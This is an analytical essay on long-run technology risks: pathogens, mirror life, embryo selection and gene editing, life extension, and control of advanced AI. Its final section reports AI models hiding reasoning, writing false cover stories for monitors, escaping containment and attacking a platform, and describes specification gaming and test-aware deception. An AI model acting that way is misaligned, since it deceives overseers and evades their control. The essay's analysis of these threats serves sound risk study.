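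A technology with few holders can be just as dangerous as one with many. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, whichever nuclear power attacks first survives, so each has a strong incentive to attack. If two such powers each had a 10% chance of striking in a given year, the risk of a strike that year would be 19%, about the same as if 210,000 holders each had a one-in-a-million chance. A single careful, well-meaning laboratory could also cause a catastrophe if its technology had a danger that nobody suspected.

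Bostrom argues that a general defence against too many people holding a dangerous technology would require extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor in real time. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that he writes almost nothing about the downsides. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, share MacAskill's worry that surveillance meant to stop engineered pandemics could also be used for repression. An attempt to restrict access to a technology could therefore help a few people lock in their rule.

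### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

Engineered pathogens are the nearest real thing to easy nuclear weapons, because pathogens multiply by themselves and the instructions for making them are easy to copy. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is nearly 900 times higher.

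In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But risk need not rise in proportion to skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, an outbreak would be only twice as likely.

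*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Rules that restrict access by location are evidently easy to dodge. But a company that runs the model itself can notice and refuse such requests, which it cannot do once people run copies on their own computers.

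An epidemic of the size in these forecasts would probably not lead to a p-risk or an s-risk. A p-risk would require a far more destructive pathogen, or so many releases that society collapsed and never recovered.

Mirror life might be that destructive. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

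The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the danger. Immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria evolved to recognise ordinary molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape both. Most existing antibiotics would not work against them. Even if doctors developed treatments for people, protecting every affected plant and animal would probably be impossible. If mirror bacteria spread through crops and ecosystems as well as people, civilisation might collapse permanently, which would make this a p-risk. The suffering would be enormous, but a disaster that stays on one planet and ends when its victims die probably falls short of an s-risk.

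Because mirror bacteria would reproduce, a single escape could be enough to cause catastrophe, so the first holder adds more risk than an increase from ten holders to a thousand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), by Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, therefore urges scientists not to create such organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that the dangers are not extraordinary. Restricting access later would be difficult. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that continued progress could lower the cost and let a wider range of people try, and writers in Think Global Health find it hard to imagine how anyone could then stop a determined attacker. Intervening at an earlier step is probably best, and some scientists would draw the line at making mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would need to build its proteins.

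### Too few holders

Access can also be too narrow. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) discusses the harms that can follow when a powerful innovation reaches only some people. Those without it may suffer extreme deprivation, for example by dying of a disease that others can treat. They may also be excluded. If most workers enhanced their minds to cooperate far more productively, the rest might be unable to take part and would in effect be newly disabled. Those who have the innovation may also gain enough political power to dominate everyone else.

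Buchanan and his co-authors doubt that bans would help, because an innovation's effects on justice are hard to predict and research tends to move to countries with looser rules. They would rather speed up the spread of useful innovations, and propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation to do it. The institute would keep a list of innovations that were spreading too slowly and warn the patent holders, first privately and then publicly. If nothing improved, it could authorise a country to license other manufacturers for perhaps one to ten years, and would pay the patent holder a fair price. Rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovative companies would each have a quarter of the votes in its assembly, and none would have a veto.

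HIV drugs were slow to reach poorer countries. Combination therapy transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, at a price of more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. Even so, WHO counted only about 400,000 people on treatment in low- and middle-income countries at the end of 2003, out of some 6 million who needed it. By the end of 2024, according to UNAIDS, about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people living with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment.

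The proposed institute might have shortened the delay, but only the part caused by price. For years after the drugs became cheaper, South Africa's government still resisted providing them. Buchanan and his co-authors accept this limit, since their institute would act only where there was evidence that a licence would remove the obstacle.

Millions of people died waiting for treatment, but there is little sign that the delay changed civilisation's long-run prospects, because its causes were temporary. Most unequal access is similarly unjust but is not a p-risk.

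The inequality becomes permanent only if something stops latecomers from catching up. Suppose a technology raises a country's economic growth from 2% to 3% a year. If a rival that started out equally rich gets the technology ten years later, the first country ends up about 10% richer, and the gap stops growing. If the rival never gets it, the first country is 2.7 times as rich after a century and about 17,000 times as rich after a thousand years. No ordinary patent or trade secret lasts that long. The early holders would need to use their lead to control who else gets the technology, and they could then also ignore or take over any institute that tried to license it.

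An advantage might also reinforce itself. Some people fear this would happen if enhanced parents could always afford better enhancements for their children. Or its holders might no longer need anyone else's cooperation, which is a large part of the worry about concentrated control of AI. Buchanan and his co-authors rely on warnings, votes and waiting periods, which work only while the slow spread of an innovation can still be corrected.

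A permanent monopoly on a technology could cause a p-risk if its holders used it to lock in a bad future. It would cause an s-risk only if they also had a reason to hurt or neglect vast numbers of beings in their power.

### Arrival in the wrong order

A technology may arrive too early, even if the right people eventually get it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg observes that there was no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that earlier vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics that European contact brought to the Americas. He seems to assume that the people who carried the diseases would also have brought vaccines and shared them, but developing a protective technology first helps only if it reaches those who need it.

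A harmful technology remains dangerous until its remedy arrives. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year during that gap, the total risk is about 2% over two years and 9.6% over ten. Differential technology development therefore aims to have protective technologies arrive first. The gap causes a p-risk if a disaster during it would be permanent, like extinction; otherwise, a late remedy still ends the danger.

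The order in which technologies arrive can also have lasting effects without any disaster. Sandberg notes that the first technology in a field can set the standard for later ones, attract most of the investment and shape the rules. Adam Day of the United Nations University, at a debate covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), complained that technologies often get serious regulatory attention only once markets depend on them. For s-risks, this early influence may matter more than the danger of a sudden disaster. If companies built an industry on digital minds before anyone knew whether such minds could suffer, they would have strong reasons to resist evidence of suffering.

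### Withholding something valuable for good

Excessive caution can also destroy potential. Bostrom concludes that halting all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because civilisation would stagnate permanently. By contrast, if civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, a century's delay uses up only one ten-millionth of that time, though it may deny everyone now alive a cure.

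Sandberg's history of bans suggests that it is difficult to withhold a technology permanently. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely because its dairy industry lobbied for the ban, but gave in and lifted it in 1949. Bans have worked best where the technology needs large and visible facilities, where few people want it, or where one authority makes and enforces the decision. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, for instance, which hardly anyone wanted. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. A technology valuable enough for its loss to be a p-risk would probably attract strong demand, so withholding it forever would seem to require something close to a single world authority. Institutions able to enforce such a ban could therefore also lock in a bad future by other means.

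A ban also sacrifices less if people can get the technology's benefits another way. A permanent ban on mirror organisms alone would sacrifice very little, because people can probably get the benefits without them. Their main suggested use is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these without living mirror cells. The expert roundtable summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life* called for a clear distinction between such molecules and self-replicating organisms, so that regulation does not stifle useful research.

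Withholding a technology can also prolong suffering. For example, a lasting worldwide ban on meat grown from cells might keep factory farming going. The ban would contribute to an s-risk only if factory farming then expanded far beyond its present scale.

### Benefits for some and harm for others

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. None of them had agreed to the test or stood to gain from it. In a much larger example from Bostrom, the ships and weapons that Europeans used overseas destroyed many indigenous societies, while the societies that invented the technology prospered.

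People who bear only part of a risk will accept too much of it. Suppose a project has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone on Earth and is expected to save 100,000 lives in the country that runs it. If that country has 4% of the world's population, its own expected loss is about 33,000 lives, so the project looks worthwhile to its government. But the expected loss worldwide is about 820,000 lives, even without counting future generations. A government could therefore cause a p-risk while competently looking after its own citizens.

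The harm can also come from many small decisions. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to persuade that many people.

In many such cases the result is neither a p-risk nor an s-risk, because the victims eventually make themselves heard. Residents sue a polluting factory or vote for a government that will close it. The Castle Bravo test caused an international incident. The danger is greater when the victims can never object, since those who profit then have no reason to stop and may expand the practice wherever it is profitable. Farm animals are already in this position, and a company could design a digital mind that was unable to complain. Because assessors can't rely on such victims to object, someone has to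 look for the harm on their behalf, preferably before an industry depends on the practice.

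## Assessing embryo selection, gene editing and life extension

Parents who choose their child's genes decide for someone who has no say, although the child can grow up and object. The choice may also affect grandchildren and everyone after them, so genetic technology could cause lasting harm. An assessor first needs to know how large the genetic changes are, because a few generations of ordinary marriages can dilute a small change to almost nothing.

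### What companies offer and what laws forbid

Doctors have long tested embryos and pregnancies for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases, but polygenic embryo screening is newer. A laboratory reads the DNA of embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and gives each one a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid as American start-ups that sell such scores. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence.

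Porneso quotes a December 2025 statement in which the American Society for Reproductive Medicine found that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this screening. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics also advises against using polygenic scores in clinics, though neither statement is legally binding.

Heritable editing goes further, because it changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child will pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for three years. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit the practice, according to *Briefly Noted* in Biopolitical Times, which is published by an advocacy group that opposes it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the United States Congress has attached a rider of about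 100 words to its spending bills every year for about a decade. The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, and it lapses if Congress fails to renew it in any year.

Several companies hope to edit embryos anyway, though the business is unstable. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have closed, reportedly citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes its aim as proving that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Another company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million and has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025). In a statement quoted by Piquard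 (2026) in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, its co-founder Lucas Harrington said he believes preventive editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe.

Opponents want a longer pause. Biopolitical Times' *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* endorses the biologist Paul Knoepfler's proposal for a rolling ten-year moratorium. In May 2025, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. However, one entrepreneur told a conference in Berkeley that, with enough money, he could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years.

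### What choosing the best of ten embryos achieves

A couple's embryos have different scores, and the most that selection can offer is the expected difference between the best-scoring embryo and an average one:

gain = i × σ × √R² × √½

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which for IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Porneso puts it at about 10% for a typical trait, and the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32. The factor √½, about 0.71, appears because only about half the genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents. Multiplying these three numbers gives the standard deviation of the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos, about 3.4 points. The last term, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a batch is expected to exceed the average. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so the expected gain is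 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain if the score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 15.4 points |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from embryo selection. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

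According to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, Nucleus goes further and advertises differences of 14 IQ points among one couple's embryos, while fertility doctors and geneticists urge caution. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the formula predicts a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest scores. A gap of 14 would require either more than 30 embryos or a score that explains about 18%. Without selection, parents would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so even a real gap of 14 points would mean a gain of only about 7.

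For a population, the gain is tiny. If 1% of births in each generation gain 5 points, the average IQ rises by 0.05 points a generation. IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, so if all those families had selected for IQ, the national average for that year's babies would have risen by about 0.13 points. Without any genetic selection, average test scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a rate that adds 0.05 points in about two months.

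The effect is larger at the extremes. IQs above 145 would be about three times as common among the selected children as among other people. But if the selected children made up 1% of the population, the total number of people with such IQs would rise by only about 2%.

Real gains would be smaller. A typical IVF cycle yields 10 to 20 eggs, and only a few become embryos that a clinic can implant. Porneso notes that this makes selection a poor fit for infertile couples, who are the main users of IVF. If the best embryo fails to produce a pregnancy, the parents have to use the next one. Most scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict less well for everyone else. Scores also reflect some effects of upbringing, since parents who pass on variants associated with education often provide more education too. Those effects help predict differences between strangers but not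 between siblings. With five embryos and a score that explains only 5% of the variation once upbringing is removed, the gain falls to 2.8 points, and it would be smaller still for parents who also select for health.

Even the full 5-point IQ gain would be hard to notice in one family. If ordinary siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 64% of the time, compared with 50% without selection.

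### Repeated selection and editing

If the chosen child has children with someone whose parents did not select, those children inherit half the advantage on average, about 2.6 points. After five such generations, less than 0.2 points remain. A single round of selection therefore fails the test of persistence unless something renews or protects the advantage.

Embryo selection could also be repeated over several rounds in a laboratory. If scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, they could breed the best embryos with each other without waiting for them to grow up. At about 5 IQ points a round, five rounds would add about 26 points, though each round would leave less variation to select from. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed far better polygenic scores and estimated up to 65 points from five rounds. Repeated selection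 would also be much riskier than ordinary selection, because repeated inbreeding gives a child many identical pairs of DNA segments, and harmful recessive variants cause damage when a child inherits two copies.

Gene editing, unlike embryo selection, can introduce variants that neither parent carries. Visscher and colleagues modelled what would happen if a future clinic could change up to ten variants for each of five diseases, assuming that the variants statistically associated with a disease cause it.

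| Disease | Assumed lifetime risk | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The falls for diabetes and heart disease are so steep because strongly protective variants exist but few people carry them. In the model, five edits lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations. Intelligence would be harder to raise. Visscher and colleagues say that most variants shift a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points per copy. Gaining 15 points would therefore take at least 50 edits, each changing both copies, even if scientists had correctly identified every causal variant.

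Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) quickly objected, in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues had already listed many of the reasons. Scientists know few causal variants for common diseases, and in their model of heart disease, misidentifying the two most important ones cut the predicted fold reduction in risk by more than two-thirds. A variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. New treatments might make the edits pointless by the time the children are old enough to fall ill. Visscher's group thinks editing tens or hundreds of variants could become technically possible in about 30 years. An *Author Correction* (2025) to their paper added two earlier simulation studies that it had left out.

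Clinics also cannot fully check an edited embryo. Editing tools often change some of its cells and miss others, which biologists call mosaicism, and a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing. Newer tools that avoid cutting both strands of DNA do less damage. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported that one of them, base editing, had not caused the widespread chromosomal damage seen with the original method. But the embryos still showed mosaicism and unintended edits, as Biopolitical Times stresses. Nucleus plans to pay for the next phase of the research.

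Few parents need editing to avoid disease, because ordinary screening can usually find them a healthy embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. A company that wanted many customers would therefore have to offer editing for other purposes. The biologist Max Berry drew that conclusion at the Berkeley conference, presenting a slide that said germline modification is only for enhancement.

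### Whether a genetic upper class would last

D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some wealthy families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Visscher and colleagues modelled how inequality in disease risk would change as gene editing spread. It rose at first, and fell below its starting level only once more than half the population had edited genomes. If editing remained limited to a rich minority, depression and heart disease might become concentrated among the poor.

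Whether the advantage would last depends heavily on marriage. In a simple model, selection raises the IQ of a small group by 5 points every generation, while nobody else has access. A share m of the group's members marry outsiders, and their children stay in the group. The group's advantage eventually settles at 10/m points, because intermarriage then removes as much in each generation as selection adds.

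| Share who marry outsiders | Eventual advantage | Left ten generations after selection stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 points | 35% |
| 50% | 20 points | 6% |
| 100% | 10 points | 0.1% |

The 50 points are not a forecast, since reaching anything like that would take centuries and the model assumes that variation never runs out and scores stay accurate. Porneso gives an extreme example of a score going out of date, in which one based on the schooling of sixteenth-century women would be useless for predicting education today. The figures suggest that a hereditary class needs exclusive access and social separation for hundreds of years, and that it would fade slowly if it had already closed.

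Some people fear that enhancement would split humanity into separate species. Stephen Hawking predicted that unenhanced humans would be unable to compete and might die out. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, considers a separate species very unlikely. Any two people differ at about 3 million of their DNA letters, and a human and a Neanderthal at about three times as many, so even a modest gap between species would require millions of edits. The two groups would also have to stop having children together. On one Galápagos island, a new line of finches stopped breeding with the local birds within two generations because the local birds did not find the large-beaked hybrids attractive. Kornienko doubts that humans would keep apart so strictly unless a totalitarian state forced them to. Parents also want different things for their children, so the enhanced would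 not be genetically alike.

This is a convincing reply to the fear of a new species, but a ruling class does not have to be a separate species. European aristocracies lasted for centuries without any significant genetic advantage. Kornienko accepts that greater inequality is the most realistic danger, and that the public might treat enhanced people as a separate kind even if biologists did not. She answers that new technologies usually become cheaper, and that rich people can already buy better health. The richest 1% of Americans live about 12 years longer than the poorest 1%.

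Such inequality would be unjust, but it would be a p-risk only if the enhanced permanently shut everyone else out and then wasted most of the future's value. The knowledge behind polygenic scores comes largely from published research, so it is hard to monopolise. Competition between countries may also spread the technology. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of Indian respondents favoured editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed, and they expect other governments to feel pressure to follow any country that allows it. That pressure would weaken a monopoly, but it would also make it harder for any country to go slowly.

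### Lost diversity and state control

Another worry is that everyone will choose the same genes and leave humanity vulnerable. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering, collects objections to his own cause in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, written under the name tsvibt. He gives the example of Holstein cows, which number many millions but have only as much genetic diversity as a natural population of fewer than 100 animals. Parents could also discard variants whose benefits don't show where they live. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but researchers studying it in a country without malaria would see only its harms.

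Visscher and colleagues think the worry about genetic uniformity is mostly unfounded for editing, because tens of thousands of locations in the genome influence common traits and a clinic would change only a few. They add that people fight new diseases mainly with medicine rather than genetic variety. Cattle breeders can use a handful of males to sire a whole generation, which no clinic can do with people. As long as most people conceive naturally, even popular edits would leave the population's genetic variants largely intact. Laboratories could also store discarded variants as data and reintroduce them later. A permanent loss of potential through uniformity seems to require near-universal editing for many generations, with no surviving records of the lost variants.

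A state could impose that kind of uniformity, and it might have worse aims than health. Benson-Tilsen points out that political attitudes and personality have substantial genetic components, so a government could select children for obedience or a willingness to use violence, though it could also select against malevolent traits. Present methods would achieve little. If a score explained 5% of the variation in obedience, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the trait by about a quarter of a standard deviation, making the average child more obedient than about 60% of the previous generation. The state would have to put every pregnancy through IVF to achieve this, which would cost much more than securing obedience through schools and police.

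Such a programme would also be slow. A regime with a 1% yearly chance of ending has a 78% chance of surviving the 25 years it takes the first designed children to grow up, but only a 28% chance of surviving five generations, or 125 years. Selection for obedience is therefore more likely to strengthen an already durable regime than to make a regime durable.

Kornienko concludes that fear of tyranny is a poor reason for a ban, because a government willing to control all reproduction would ignore it. She adds that China prosecuted He Jiankui, even though it often acts independently of other countries. Her argument depends on such a government having equally good technology with or without a ban. But decades of legal use would produce accurate scores, cheap procedures and thousands of trained staff, all of which a later regime could take over. Under a ban, the regime would have to develop most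 of this itself. This difference matters more for editing many variants at once, which nobody can do yet, than for screening, which companies already sell.

### Greater intelligence without better morals

Persson and Savulescu's best-known argument, made in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), is that cognitive enhancement adds to the danger of "ultimate harm" unless moral enhancement accompanies it. Ultimate harm means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. The argument applies regardless of who gets enhancement. It starts from the claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. One person with a gun can kill many others in minutes, but almost nobody can save as many lives in that time. Scientific progress increases both powers, and it puts weapons capable of killing millions within reach of more and more people, only a few of whom have to be malicious. Cognitive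 enhancement would speed up this progress without making anyone kinder. Persson and Savulescu think altruism and a sense of fairness have a biological basis that medicine could strengthen, and that if a safe treatment existed, it should be compulsory, like education.

Their later paper on longtermism stresses partiality, which adds a second reason. They accept William MacAskill's observation that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake and rarely harm them for its own sake, but they do not share his optimism. On this view, not only potential terrorists but also ordinary, decent voters would need moral enhancement.

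The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that if a drug made wrongdoing impossible, people would lose what Milton called the freedom to fall, and there would be no virtue in doing right. He also thought that reasoning and education are the main means of moral improvement, since prejudice, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that clear thinking can correct. And because people need science to protect themselves from disease and disaster, he argued, holding back cognitive enhancement would also be dangerous.

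Persson and Savulescu answered that someone with a strong sense of justice is no less free than someone without it, since both act for reasons. That seems right if a treatment makes people more sympathetic, but not if it makes certain acts impossible. Their case is weaker on the treatment itself. The hormone oxytocin once looked promising because it seemed to increase trust, but later experiments found that it could also increase favouritism towards one's own group, and other researchers struggled to reproduce the original effect. A compulsory programme would also give a government the same power over its citizens' values that makes state selection alarming.

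Benson-Tilsen's list includes a similar warning. Enhanced people might invent dangerous technology faster without making humanity any wiser, and others could misuse it even if the inventors meant well. If genetic variants that raise test scores also reduced kindness, selecting for them would make people less kind without anyone noticing, because no score measures kindness well. He still expects very intelligent people to make moral progress. Kornienko offers some evidence for optimism, noting that mathematicians have abilities far beyond the average but have not formed supremacist movements. This observation is about typical members of a talented group, so it doesn't refute Persson and Savulescu's argument, which depends on only a few exceptions.

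The small size of the effect is a better reason to worry less about embryo selection. A 2% increase in the number of people with IQs above 145 is small compared with GovAI's scenario, in which an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make dangerous viruses. The effect would also be slow, since a child conceived in 2027 won't turn 20 until at least 2047. Persson and Savulescu's argument applies much more strongly to anything that soon increases the scientific ability of many people at once.

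### What people would lose without enhancement

The same delay undermines one of the most ambitious claims in favour of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that AI will probably destroy the world, and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing it. That generation can help only if it grows up before the catastrophe happens.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) make a more general argument in *The Reversal Test*. They ask anyone who opposes raising a trait such as intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Most people say no. They then need to explain why the present level is best; otherwise, they may just prefer what they are used to. The test does not show that enhancement is good. An opponent can reply that social institutions have adapted to people as they are, or that the transition would be too dangerous. But those are reasons to be careful about particular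 changes, and they may weaken as evidence accumulates.

Bostrom raises a larger worry, that banning genetic enhancement could permanently block the way to posthumanity. Such a ban would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted and no other route led to most of the same value. A rolling ten-year moratorium meets neither condition at present. Visscher and colleagues expect treatments that edit the cells of living patients to make heritable editing unnecessary for some diseases, with the advantage that adults can decide for themselves. Someone who expects most future value to come from digital minds has even less reason to think that the long-run future depends on human embryos. Waiting would mainly harm the next few generations. If the table of disease risks is even roughly right, millions of people in those generations will get illnesses that editing could have prevented.

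### Life extension and cryonics

Life extension, meaning slowing or reversing ageing, differs from embryo selection because it would affect people who already exist, including those in power. Sandberg's estimate that dictators would gain only four years on average casts doubt on the fear of an immortal dictator, as does evidence that regimes usually outlast their rulers. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A ruler's death rarely brings freedom by itself, but it can change what the regime does. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors abandoned some of their most destructive policies. Life extension would therefore do more to preserve one person's values than to preserve dictatorship, and it would matter most for a ruler who had already dealt with coups,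 revolts and foreign enemies.

Long lives might also concentrate wealth. If a fortune grows by 3% a year after spending, it will be about 370 times as large after two centuries. An ageless owner would keep all of it, but if heirs split it in half every 30 years, each would have about six times the original sum. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, the ageless owner's share of total wealth would be seven times as large as at the start. Governments could prevent this with ordinary taxes, so long as the owners did not control the governments. Unequal access to the treatment itself would concentrate wealth further, but a cheap drug could spread widely once its patents expired.

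Life extension could also slow moral change, which is harder to correct with taxes. If everyone lives to 80 and the population is stable, deaths and births replace 37.5% of it every 30 years. If nobody aged and only accidents killed people, at a rate of one in a thousand each year, the figure would be about 3%. How much this matters depends on whether societies improve because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (Baunach 2011) found that about two thirds of the change in the United States between 1988 and 2006 came from individuals changing their views, and one third from generational replacement. Scientific fields also change in both ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin 2019) found that when eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published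 about 8% more in their fields.

So change would probably slow down without stopping. Part of the resistance to change may come from ageing brains, which a good treatment would keep young. People who expected to be alive in 500 years would also have a selfish reason to care what happens then, which might partly overcome the partiality that troubles Persson and Savulescu. Slower turnover becomes a lock-in only if the people who stay can also shut out new arguments and new competitors.

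Delaying life extension because of these risks would leave a very large and certain harm in place. *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) compares ageing to a dragon that eats thousands of people every day while officials explain why this is natural. Ageing contributes to roughly 100,000 deaths a day, or about 365 million in a decade. Those deaths do not destroy humanity's potential, since new generations take over, so a lack of life extension is not a p-risk under most definitions. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, a ten-year delay is as bad as a one in 27 million chance of extinction. The delay is much harder to justify for someone who gives future generations less weight.

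Cryonics tries to avoid that loss for people who die too soon. After legal death, a company cools the body or the brain to about −196°C and stores it in liquid nitrogen, hoping that future doctors can repair and revive it. Several hundred people are in storage, and nobody has yet been revived. Cryonics has a negligible direct effect on the long-run future, but it could have an indirect effect if it worked, because people who expected to be revived would have less reason to rush a dangerous technology to save their own lives. Revival would also require the company to keep them frozen until the science was ready. Even a company with only a 1% yearly risk of failure would probably fail within a century, and almost everyone frozen by the first cryonics organisations in the 1960s and early 1970s later thawed, often because the money ran out.

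## Assessing who controls advanced AI

AI could change who holds power within years, whereas genetic selection would take generations. This is because whoever commands machines that do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers needs little cooperation from anyone else. The change would be a p-risk if nobody could later remove the people or AI in control, and if they wasted most of the future's potential.

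Advanced AI could cause most people to lose power in three ways. AI systems with bad goals might take control, a small group might use AI to seize power, or people might gradually lose influence because institutions no longer need them. These can overlap. For example, a group might seize power using AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, then soon lose it to those systems.

### AI systems that take control

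Developers train advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives rewards for passing tests. The system may learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted, a failure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls specification gaming. A capable system might also notice when people are testing it and behave well until it has the means to resist them. To take over, it would need goals that more power would help it achieve, access to computers outside its developers' control, and enough of an advantage in hacking, persuasion or weaponry to stop people from shutting it down.

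There is now evidence for the early steps. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who say that the two companies' unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, found that the OpenAI agents involved seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. The agents escaped and attacked another company, but apparently not to gain lasting power.

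Recovery becomes impossible once people can no longer switch AI systems off, retrain them or defeat them. That point could come long before any open conflict. If AI systems design and test their own successors, a generation with bad goals could pass those goals on, and human supervisors would be relying on test results that the systems had produced.

The best objection to treating a takeover as a permanent loss concerns what the AI systems would do afterwards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, finds it less plausible than it sounds that humans would eventually agree with each other about what is good while AI systems would disagree with them, though many people assume this. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same precise view of the best future. If people did all reach one view, the cause would probably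 be something in the world itself, perhaps the strength of the arguments, and it might influence AI systems too.

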